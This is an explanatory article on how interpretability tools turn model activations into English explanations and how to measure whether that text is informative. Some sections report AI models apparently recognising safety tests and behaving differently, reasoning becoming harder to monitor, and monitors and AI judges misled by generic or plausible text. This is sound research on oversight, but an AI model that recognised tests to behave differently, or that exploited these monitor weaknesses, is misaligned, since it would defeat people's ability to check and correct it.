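# Measuring the information in natural-language explanations from interpretability tools

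## What interpretability tools write, and what makes the text informative

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Older tools produced charts, lists of numbers and highlighted passages that specialists had to interpret. With many newer tools, a researcher selects part of a language model and gets back an English description of what that part represents, ranging from a phrase to a few paragraphs. The description is useful only if it would have been different had the model's internals been different. For example, "Structured text with a formal tone" is plausible, but it fits so much writing that a reader learns almost nothing from it about the particular case.

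A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in the brain, in that they carry the model's working state but nobody can read that state directly from the raw numbers. The model whose activations are being studied is called the target model.

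Researchers also study smaller units, such as neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as one unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network. It outputs a single number and fires when that number is positive. Neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that responds to some pattern, such as legal clauses or references to the 1980s.

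### Short labels for neurons and features

To label a neuron or feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the target model, records where the unit responds most strongly, and asks a second language model to summarise what the top excerpts have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way, and others have since applied the method to features.

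The labels were often poor. Bills and colleagues themselves observed that language models tend to write summaries that are too broad or generic, and Feldhus and Kopf add that the wording changes with the prompt and the labelling model. When another model predicted each neuron's activations from its label alone, the predictions reached a correlation of 0.8 with the actual activations for only about 1,000 neurons.

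Newer methods do better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI research agents run experiments on the neurons of a recent Qwen model and write descriptions from the results. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a large improvement, but random text is a lenient comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, the label "American places" would separate its passages from most random ones without identifying what the neuron responds to.

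### Free text about a single activation

A label summarises a unit's behaviour over a whole corpus. The other kind of explanation describes a single activation, which is the list of numbers the target model computes at one layer and one token while processing a particular text. Here the instance, meaning the particular thing the explanation is about, is that one activation.

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from the target model and inserts it into the same model while it processes a different prompt, worded to elicit a description of whatever is at that position. The model then continues the prompt as usual.

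Pan and colleagues, also in 2024, instead trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA. Their data came from synthetic conversations in which a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, gave the assistant some trait, such as talking like a pirate. Because they had the system prompt, they knew the right answer to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and could train the model on activations paired with questions and correct answers.

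Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training and called the resulting model an activation oracle. The user writes a question preceded by placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each imported activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, rescaled so that the two have the same length:

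h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in text. It was trained on about a million examples. Some were the system-prompt questions from Pan and colleagues, and others were yes/no questions adapted from seven classification tasks ("Is this sentiment positive?"). The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations. This last task needs no human labels, so its examples can come from any text.

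Question-and-answer training works only where researchers can find out what an activation should contain, which is possible only in special cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no known answers because it tests the text against the activation itself. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and estimates the original activation.

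Training has two stages. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 is given text snippets and prompted to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions z of each activation h, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate AR(z). A candidate gets a higher reward when the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖² is smaller, and the update makes high-reward descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the true activations as targets.

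Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in that objective rewards readable text, or even text whose meaning is connected to the content of the activation. The text stays readable because the verbalizer already writes readable text after the warm start, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far during training. The summaries used short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and that style persisted to the end of training. So at least part of any NLA explanation comes from the way Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries, and would be there whatever the activation.

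Oracles and NLAs also differ in what a user can infer from a striking answer. A researcher who asks an oracle whether the target model represents the user as Russian has already supplied the idea, so the oracle can produce a plausible reply from the question alone. An NLA takes no question, so if its explanation mentions Russian, the idea did not come from the researcher's wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this when studying an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the model produced any, and the team later found malformed training data that would account for the behaviour. The drawback is that the user cannot steer an NLA towards the point of interest and has to read several hundred tokens per activation.

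### Safety work that depends on the text

Anthropic has already put NLAs to practical use, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. One concern was that a model might behave well in a safety test because it had recognised the test. Anthropic reports that the NLA explanations showed signs of such recognition for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The researchers counted these signs by having a language model grade the explanations. Two researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader read the explanations much as the researchers did, but not that the explanations were right about the target model. The researchers had to check that indirectly, for instance by making the tests more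 realistic and confirming that the signs became rarer.

Reading a model's internals is becoming more important because reading its written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in the Anthropic interpretability team's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that turn activations into text are an obvious candidate for this monitoring. But Anthropic warns that NLA explanations can be wrong, and its researchers look for support from independent methods before they fully trust a finding.

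A monitor that relies on explanations can fail without anyone noticing. If the explainer writes "weighing the available options before responding" in both harmless and harmful cases, the monitor will appear to work even though its log doesn't distinguish between them. Stock text can also cause uninformative alarms. If a phrase about deception appears in every explanation, it will raise alarms whether or not the model is being deceptive.

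### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A single NLA explanation can mix good and bad text, so asking whether it is "good" raises several questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and applied the verbalizer at the line break. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended its second line with "rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a line about a white jacket and painting in the summer, which is not in the prompt.

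Fluency is how natural and well formed the text is. Readers notice it first, but it can decline while the other properties improve. During NLA training, writing quality declined steadily while the explanations became better at conveying facts the researchers knew to be present. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

A statement is more specific when it would fit fewer instances, whether or not it is true of the one being explained. "Korean historical records" fits fewer texts than "history", and the name of a particular king fits fewer still. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, use "vagueness" for the opposite fault, an answer too generic to be shown false. They distinguish it from hallucination, where the oracle outputs something false. The distinction matters because reducing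 one can increase the other. When they switched to training data that made the oracle's answers more specific, the hallucination count rose at first. They attribute the rise to the additional specific claims, which a judge can mark wrong.

A statement is true if it holds for the instance. Readers often settle for plausibility, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that explanations written by language models score well on plausibility but are not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to match what the model does.

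An explanation is informative about its instance if it helps a reader pick that instance out from the others it might have been. A true explanation can fail to do this, as "The text contains words" does, and an explanation can be informative even when what it says is false. In another of the NLA examples, the explanation cited a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The passage did concern Korean historical records, so a reader who knew how this explainer tends to err could still have used the false citation to rule out nearly every other subject.

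The last property is the source of the information, which can't be determined from the text alone. An activation carries much of the text that the target model has just processed. An explainer may recover that text and reason about it afresh, giving an answer that any outside reader of the prompt could have given. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and describe it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles. Some experiments are designed to rule it out, but most uses of an explainer have no such safeguard. In one such experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompts, so no reconstruction of them could contain it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that works from a model's internals.

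### Counting information in bits

Informativeness has a standard measure, which comes from information theory. Entropy expresses how uncertain someone is about which of several possibilities is the actual one. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. For N equally likely possibilities the formula reduces to log₂ N, the number of yes/no questions needed to find the right one when each question halves what is left.

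A coin is hidden under one of the 64 squares of a chessboard, each equally likely, so the entropy of its location is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Someone who knows where the coin is names the colour of its square. That leaves 32 squares, or 5 bits, so the message carried 1 bit of information. If she had named the column instead, 8 squares would be left, or 3 bits, and the message would have carried 3 bits.

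Mutual information is this reduction, averaged over everything the speaker might say. With X for the instance and E for the explanation,

I(X; E) = H(X) − H(X | E)

where H(X | E) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the explanation. Some papers use natural logarithms and give the result in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Varying the speaker's accuracy in the chessboard example shows how mutual information behaves. A speaker who names the right colour nine times in ten conveys about 0.53 bits, and one who is right half the time conveys nothing. One who always names the wrong colour conveys a full bit, as much as an honest speaker, because a listener who knows her habit can reverse what she says. Mutual information therefore measures what an ideally informed reader could extract, even though a reader who takes the liar at her word is misled every time.

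Variation in messages adds information about an instance only to the extent that it depends on the instance. If a speaker names the square's colour and also reports the toss of a fair coin, she has four equally likely messages instead of two. The entropy of her messages rises from 1 bit to 2, but they still carry only 1 bit about the square.

The result also depends on the pool of possibilities. If everyone already knows that the coin lies under a white square, the message "white" adds no information. Similarly, "formal tone" helps to pick out one contract among limericks but not among other contracts. An explanation therefore has no fixed number of bits, and a score means little unless the reader knows which instances were compared.

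### Eight passages and five explainers

An artificial case small enough to work out by hand shows how a test responds to explanations whose merits are known in advance. Suppose a target model reads one of eight equally likely passages. Four give advice about trademarks: a brewery's name, a surfboard logo, a radio jingle and the colour of a tractor. Four are about cookery: a rye loaf, a lamb stew, a plum jam and a leek soup. Each of these details occurs in only one passage. Each passage yields one activation, so identifying the activation is the same as identifying the passage.

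Five imaginary explainers describe these activations.

| Explainer | Rule | Text for the brewery passage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Writes the same true but empty sentence every time | "The text uses words in a meaningful order." |
| Topic-only | Names the topic | "Trademark advice." |
| Random-detail | Names the topic and adds a detail drawn afresh from 16 invented ones for that topic | "Trademark advice about a ferry company" on one run, "about a chess club" on the next |
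| True-detail | Names the topic and the passage's own distinguishing detail | "Trademark advice about a brewery's name." |
| False-detail | Names the topic and a wrong detail that is fixed and unique to the passage | "Trademark advice about a dental clinic", on every run |

Random-detail picks each of its 16 details with equal probability, regardless of which of the four passages on that topic is being explained. False-detail uses a fixed detail for each passage. For example, the brewery passage always gets the dental clinic, and no other passage does. None of the invented or wrong details appears in any of the eight passages, so a reader who has the passages can always recognise these details as false.

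The rules specify what each explainer writes, but not where it gets the information. True-detail might have read the brewery's name from the activation, or someone might have given it the passage. A reader who has only one explanation, without the passage, would find the ferry company, the brewery or the dental clinic equally credible.

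## Why fluent explanations are taken for specific ones

Someone who reads a single explanation can tell whether it is clear and sounds right, but can't tell from the text alone whether it would fit neighbouring cases just as well. Psychologists found the same problem long ago with descriptions of people. Their experiments are only an analogy for descriptions of AI models, but they separate truth from specificity more clearly than most of the AI work does.

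### Generic descriptions of people

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later he gave each one a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." Forer had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book.

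The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was about 4.3, and only five students gave less than 4. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 as true.

All but one of the students accepted the statement about self-criticism, and most people probably are critical of themselves at times. Forer calls a statement universally valid if it applies equally well to most or all of a population. A reader can correctly agree with such a statement, but that agreement is not evidence that the test works. "Constant", the imaginary explainer that always writes "The text uses words in a meaningful order", would pass the same kind of check on every passage.

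Forer also asked the students to rate the questionnaire itself, and their ratings were not significantly related to the number of statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. This should concern anyone who judges an interpretability tool by whether its output seems about right.

Forer believed that people take such general truths to be specific to them, but his rating questions didn't ask about that. Later researchers did ask, and *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews their conflicting results. In several studies, participants rated a generic sketch as more accurate when told it was specifically for them than when told it was true of people generally. In others, participants thought their sketch was truer of themselves than of people in general. Both findings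 suggest that people overestimate how personal a generic description is.

When Greene (1977) asked participants whether a generic personality sketch described them as unique individuals, they said it did not and recognised that it would fit their classmates equally well, but they still called it accurate. Harris and Greene (1984) compared generic sketches with genuine results from a personality inventory. Participants rated the generic sketches as more accurate but less specific to them, so an evaluator who collected only accuracy ratings would have chosen the generic sketches over the genuine results.

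Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a researcher's question prompts them to. If so, the rating form is partly at fault, and raters who are asked only whether an explanation is accurate will tend to give generic text high scores.

The analogy with AI explanations is imperfect. People accept flattering personality sketches more readily than unflattering ones, and a description of a neuron doesn't flatter its reader, which removes one reason to accept it. But Forer's students could compare each statement with what they knew about themselves, while a reader of an activation's description usually has no independent knowledge to check it against.

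People also cite a field experiment on photocopying as evidence that an explanation can work without any content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters ask people at a library copier to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. 93% agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which tells the listener nothing new. With twenty pages, adding that reason did not increase agreement.

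The copier study is weak support for any general claim about explanations. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the study has more than 1,500 citations, many of them unsceptical. The blogger searched for replications and found four studies by Folkes (1985), which did not reproduce the original pattern. People complied less when the reason was a poor one, such as not wanting to wait, so they were evidently listening to it. Granting a stranger a small favour is also very different from judging whether a description is informative.

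### Whether ratings predict usefulness

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of AI models on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from five methods, including LIME, which lists the words or attributes that most affected a prediction and gives each a weight.

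In one part of the experiment, students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They also rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the model had reached its output. If the ratings were a good guide to usefulness, students should have predicted better after explanations they rated highly.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with higher accuracy. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range was almost the same for income records. These intervals allow for a modest relationship, and Hase and Bansal note that they had not ruled one out.

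Methods with higher average ratings also didn't consistently help students more. LIME had the highest ratings on income records and improved students' predictions there by about 11 points. A combination of four methods also received high ratings but produced no clear improvement. A method that showed a similar example received the lowest ratings on income records, yet it was the only one that clearly helped students predict the effect of alterations when Hase and Bansal pooled the two kinds of data. The explanations were mostly weights, rules and examples, so the experiment provides evidence about ratings but little about prose.

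### Plausible text and AI judges

Researchers who have thousands of explanations to rate usually have another model rate them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how explanations affect 14 model judges that accept both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke errors, with 96 wrong candidate answers and 84 right ones.

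Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote plain justifications of a given answer, and chains of thought that it produced together with the answer. It also rewrote the chains of thought persuasively, using 41 rhetorical techniques. As controls, the researchers used a vacuous text, which was a fixed paragraph about "key visual elements" and "salient features" that would suit any image, and a mismatched text, which was a chain of thought from another question in the same domain.

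| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Perplexity | Reading grade | Distinct words | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 45 | 9.9 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 53 | 10.1 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 60 | 11.1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | 32 | 16.7 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
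| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 53 | 10.6 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Perplexity measures how hard the text is for an older language model, GPT-2, to predict, so a lower figure means more fluent text. The reading grade is the US school grade needed to understand the text, and the next column gives the share of words that are distinct. Entailment is another model's estimate of the probability that the explanation implies the candidate answer.

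All the plausible explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They also cut the rejection of right answers by almost as much. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes/no judgements, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its readiness to accept. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

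d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to accept. With plausible explanations, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while d′ rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no change. The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the change would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. Yet the judges accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when those answers came with a plausible one.

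The effect averaged about 20 points for the open models used as judges and was smaller for most of the proprietary ones. Two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images.

The measures of surface quality differ little among the plausible explanations. Entailment does separate them, with plain justifications highest, then persuasive ones, then chains of thought. But it does not predict which did the most damage, because chains of thought had the largest effect. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the drop in rejections either.

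The vacuous text is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of fluent but empty explanations. It had the lowest perplexity of all the texts, and the judges became slightly stricter when they saw it. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of good writing, though. Human annotators gave the vacuous text only 3.2 out of 5 for readability, against about 4.8 for the plausible explanations they rated. The mismatched text was more readable than the vacuous text, at 4.1, but made the judges far stricter, presumably because it discussed the wrong question. Relevant support for the answer seems to have made the judges lenient, and fluency without that support had no such effect.

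### Mistaking fluency for truth or for specificity

The judges in this experiment decided whether an answer was correct, not whether an explanation would fit other images. Many of the misleading explanations were quite specific. One explanation of a chart named the two countries whose lines finished lowest and said which was just above the other. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because of details like these is making the kind of mistake invited by "False-detail" (the explainer that writes "dental clinic" for the brewery passage), rather than mistaking stock text for a specific description.

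The evidence on specificity comes from the personality studies, in which researchers varied the label on the sketch or the question they asked about it, but not the quality of the writing. To show that readers mistake fluency for specificity, an experimenter would have to write the same explanation well and badly, keeping the content fixed, and ask readers how many other cases it would fit. None of these studies did that. One related prediction, that fluent false accounts would be harder to reject than simple word swaps, failed in a matching test described later.

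It is reasonable to suspect that fluent text passes for specific text, but the evidence is only indirect. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people often accept a generic description as a description of themselves without considering whom else it would fit. There is also good evidence, for the models Cai and colleagues tested, that relevant, plausible text can make AI judges accept false answers. Neither result comes from explanations of neurons or activations.

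### Rubrics that ask for specificity

Greene's participants did better when he asked them about uniqueness, so an obvious remedy is to ask raters to score specificity. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, May 2026), four models classified images of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects from a few labelled examples and explained their choices. A judge model then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including specificity.

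The specificity score depends on how many of the features in an explanation are "precise, concrete, and non-generic". An explanation with no such features gets 1, and one with only such features gets 5. The judge considers only the image being classified and does not need to know about other classes. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues say that a judge can assess specificity from the explanation alone. On a sample of 192 explanations, the judge's specificity scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the average human score, so the rubric measures something on which people and the judge model broadly agree.

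It would correctly give 1 to "Constant", whose usual sentence contains nothing precise. But suppose "Constant" wrote "Trademark advice about a brewery's name" for all eight passages. A judge who saw one explanation at a time would give it a high score every time, even for the plum jam and the leek soup. A reader still couldn't use the explanation to work out which passage the model had read, because it would be the same for all eight.

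"False-detail" describes the brewery passage as "Trademark advice about a dental clinic", which is as precise as the true description and would get the same specificity score. That is reasonable if truth is scored separately, as it is in this study, where another of the nine scores covers hallucination. A judge who could see the brewery passage would mark the explanation as specific and false, but "Trademark advice about a ferry company" from "Random-detail" would get the same two scores. Someone who knows how the two explainers work can identify the passage from the dental clinic, because "False-detail" uses that detail only for the brewery. The ferry company could have come from any of the four trademark passages. No score for a single explanation can reveal this difference, because it depends on what the explainers write about the other passages.

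Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also scored local discriminativeness, which is whether the features in an explanation separate the chosen class from the other candidates. The average score fell from 3.86 to 3.40 when the number of candidate classes rose from two to four, while no other score, including specificity, fell significantly. This is to be expected, because features that separate a flower from one alternative may not separate it from three, even if the wording is just as precise. Discriminativeness also correlated more strongly with whether the model had classified the image correctly, with rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.35, compared with roughly 0.13 to 0.18 for specificity.

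The study also defines a global version of the score, which would require the judge to know every class in the dataset. Of the scores it describes, this one comes closest to measuring how informative an explanation is. The study did not measure it because a single trial doesn't provide enough information.

### When plausibility is a reasonable aim

Feldhus and Kopf warn that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model, but plausibility still has value. People who have to act on a model's output need an explanation they can follow, so their ratings of its clarity measure something they want. An unreadable explanation would also have failed Hase and Bansal's test, however faithful, because students could not have used it to predict anything. The loss of writing quality during NLA training is therefore a real drawback, even if the text carries more information by the end.

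A judge can change its verdict because of an explanation without being fooled. If the model that wrote the explanation is usually right, its argument is some evidence for the answer. Without explanations, the judges in the October study rejected nearly a quarter of the right answers, and plausible explanations roughly halved that error.

Judges also do better when they can consult the source. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks for 11 of the judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition. Telling judges to work out their own answer first also increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to explanations alone, and telling them to be conservative increased it by 25%. The benefit was uneven, and one judge did slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

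The effect remained even when the judges had the source. They answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly when asked directly, but adding a persuasive explanation to deliberately wrong answers reduced the share they rejected from 84% to 77%.

A rater cannot consult an activation in the same way, and the best substitute is usually the passage the target model was processing. A rater who has the carrot couplet can see that the line about a white jacket is not in it. But the passage doesn't show what the explainer writes about other passages, which the rater can learn only by reading many of the explainer's explanations together.

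## Detecting templates in a batch of explanations

The easiest test is to collect a few hundred explanations from one explainer and compare them with each other. This requires only the texts, not access to the target model or knowledge of what the activations contain. It can reveal a template, which is wording or structure that the explainer repeats regardless of the instance.

### Five measures of repetition

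Text-generation researchers have developed many measures of how repetitive a set of texts is. Five of them cover most of what a reader needs to detect templates in a batch of explanations.

The share of unique strings is the number of different explanations divided by the total number. It suits short feature labels, which explainers sometimes reuse word for word. It is not very informative for longer texts, because changing a single word makes a new string.

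Distinct-n counts sequences of n consecutive words across the whole batch:

distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences

For example, "Trademark advice about a brewery's name" and "Trademark advice about a surfboard logo" contain five two-word sequences each. They share three, so only seven of the ten sequences are distinct, and distinct-2 is 0.7.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in one or more reference texts. A researcher scores each explanation using the others as references and averages the results, so a high score means the batch is repetitive.

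The compression ratio is the size of all the explanations joined into one file, divided by the size of that file after compression. Programs such as gzip save space by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier copies, so repetitive text has a higher ratio.

All four measures depend on exact wording, so they would miss an explainer that makes the same point in different words each time. Average embedding similarity can detect this kind of repetition. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and average embedding similarity is the mean of this value over all pairs of texts.

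The scores also depend on how long the texts are and how many there are:

| Measure | More repetitive when | Effect of longer texts | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unique strings | Lower | Tends to rise, as exact copies become less likely | Falls if the explainer has a limited stock of texts |
| Distinct-n | Lower | Falls | Falls |
| Self-BLEU | Higher | Weak | Rises, as each text has more references to match |
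| Compression ratio | Higher | Rises | Rises, then levels off |
| Average embedding similarity | Higher | Varies with the embedding model | None on average, but the estimate becomes steadier |

Distinct-n is especially easy to misread. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that it falls as texts get longer even if the underlying distribution of words stays the same. Each extra word adds to the total, but adds to the number of different words only if it is new. They therefore divide the number of different words, N, by the number expected if all C words in the batch had been drawn at random from a vocabulary of V words:

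adjusted distinct = N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Under this formula, completely random text from a vocabulary of 30,522 words would have a distinct-1 of about 0.98 over 1,000 words but only 0.29 over 100,000.

Length also affects compression. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) compared news articles averaging 452 words with human-written summaries averaging 52. The articles had a compression ratio of 2.62 and the summaries 2.28, which makes the articles look more repetitive. Cutting all the texts for a given story to the length of the shortest lowered the ratios to 2.27 and 2.19 and removed most of the gap.

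Someone comparing two explainers should therefore use the same number of explanations from each, on the same instances, cut to the same length. Length is less of a problem with the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that these produce 130 tokens on average, with a maximum of 150. Drawing several random batches also helps, since one batch may happen to be more varied than another.

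No fixed score separates templated batches from varied ones, so a researcher needs a baseline, such as human descriptions of the same passages. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting compression ratio, self-BLEU and the repetition of long word sequences together, because these measures overlap little. They found BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings of individual words, less useful because it stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 for all nine of their sources of news text. Self-BLEU and BERTScore are also slow on large batches because they compare texts in pairs, and 1,000 explanations make 499,500 pairs.

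One variant of the compression ratio is well suited to finding templates. Shaib and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech and compressed the result, which detects repeated sentence structures even when the words differ. Of all their measures, this one showed the most differences between human and AI summaries.

### The three-part format of one NLA

In May 2026 the blogger behind the newsletter iter.ca ran the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 40,000 randomly chosen tokens, half from chat conversations and half from text like that used to pretrain language models. Almost all the explanations the blogger read had the same three parts, each one or two sentences long. The first names the kind of document and its subject, the second quotes some of the surrounding text and comments on it, and the third describes the current token, usually beginning with "Final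 token".

In chat conversations, 80% of the explanations opened with the word "Structured", compared with 7% for other text. Half the sample was chat, so guessing "chat" whenever an explanation began with "Structured" and "other text" whenever it didn't would be right about 86% of the time. But the word barely helps distinguish one chat from another, which someone auditing a chatbot usually needs to do.

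The blogger thinks the format probably comes from the summaries used in the warm start. For the open models, the prompt for those summaries specified two or three paragraphs, with examples from the text and a last paragraph about the final token. The explanations of Claude models support this account. In their prompt, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for four or five features, again ending with the last token, and their explanation of the carrot couplet has five paragraphs, the last beginning "Final token".

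Reinforcement learning can remove phrases that the verbalizer learned during the warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained NLAs on a small Qwen model and added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 steps. They attribute this to the 150-token limit on explanations, since words that never change use up space without helping the reconstructor.

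They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, using metaphors that were harder to separate from the content. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Their ordinary NLA, trained without any of this, still wrote in three parts, with the last beginning "Final token". Those words probably persist because training penalises them very little and they introduce something that changes from one activation to the next. An explainer that isn't trained to reconstruct anything, such as a language model summarising a neuron's top excerpts, is under no such pressure to drop its stock phrases.

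### Which parts the reconstructor needs

To find out which parts of the Gemma explanations mattered, the blogger deleted some parts and gave the rest to the reconstructor. Removing the first two parts increased the error only a little, while removing just the last part increased it much more.

This result might only reflect how the reconstructor was trained. It had learned from complete explanations, so it might do badly on any text with a missing ending, whatever the ending contained. An experiment by Zhang and Turner partly answers this objection. They trained an NLA whose warm-start summaries contained only the last paragraph, so the reconstructor never got used to the other two. This NLA explained 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained on full summaries. The experiment is not conclusive, because the verbalizer could have learned to put some of the missing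 content into its one paragraph.

The blogger also tried replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation, which was consistently worse than deleting them. Evidently the reconstructor uses what the paragraphs contain, and the wrong content moves its estimate in the wrong direction. If it had been ignoring them, replacing them should have made no difference.

A part can also matter for reconstruction but be of little use to a person. The last part mostly describes the final token, which anyone with the passage can see. The opening description of the document matters less for reconstruction but might help a reader who has to pick out the right passage among many.

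### Removing the template and scoring the rest

To remove a template and see what is left, a reader can first list the openings and long word sequences that recur across the batch. The diversity software that Shaib and colleagues released can list these, along with recurring sequences of parts of speech. The reader then deletes the fixed wording but keeps whatever fills the gaps in it.

One of Zhang and Turner's examples shows why the words that fill a template's gaps matter. The passage was a fitness article that broke off partway through the word "exercise", and the last part of the explanation began by naming "exer" as the final token. Removing the template's wording deletes "final token" but keeps "exer". That fragment would rule out nearly every other place in a collection of texts, even though the sentence around it follows the usual pattern.

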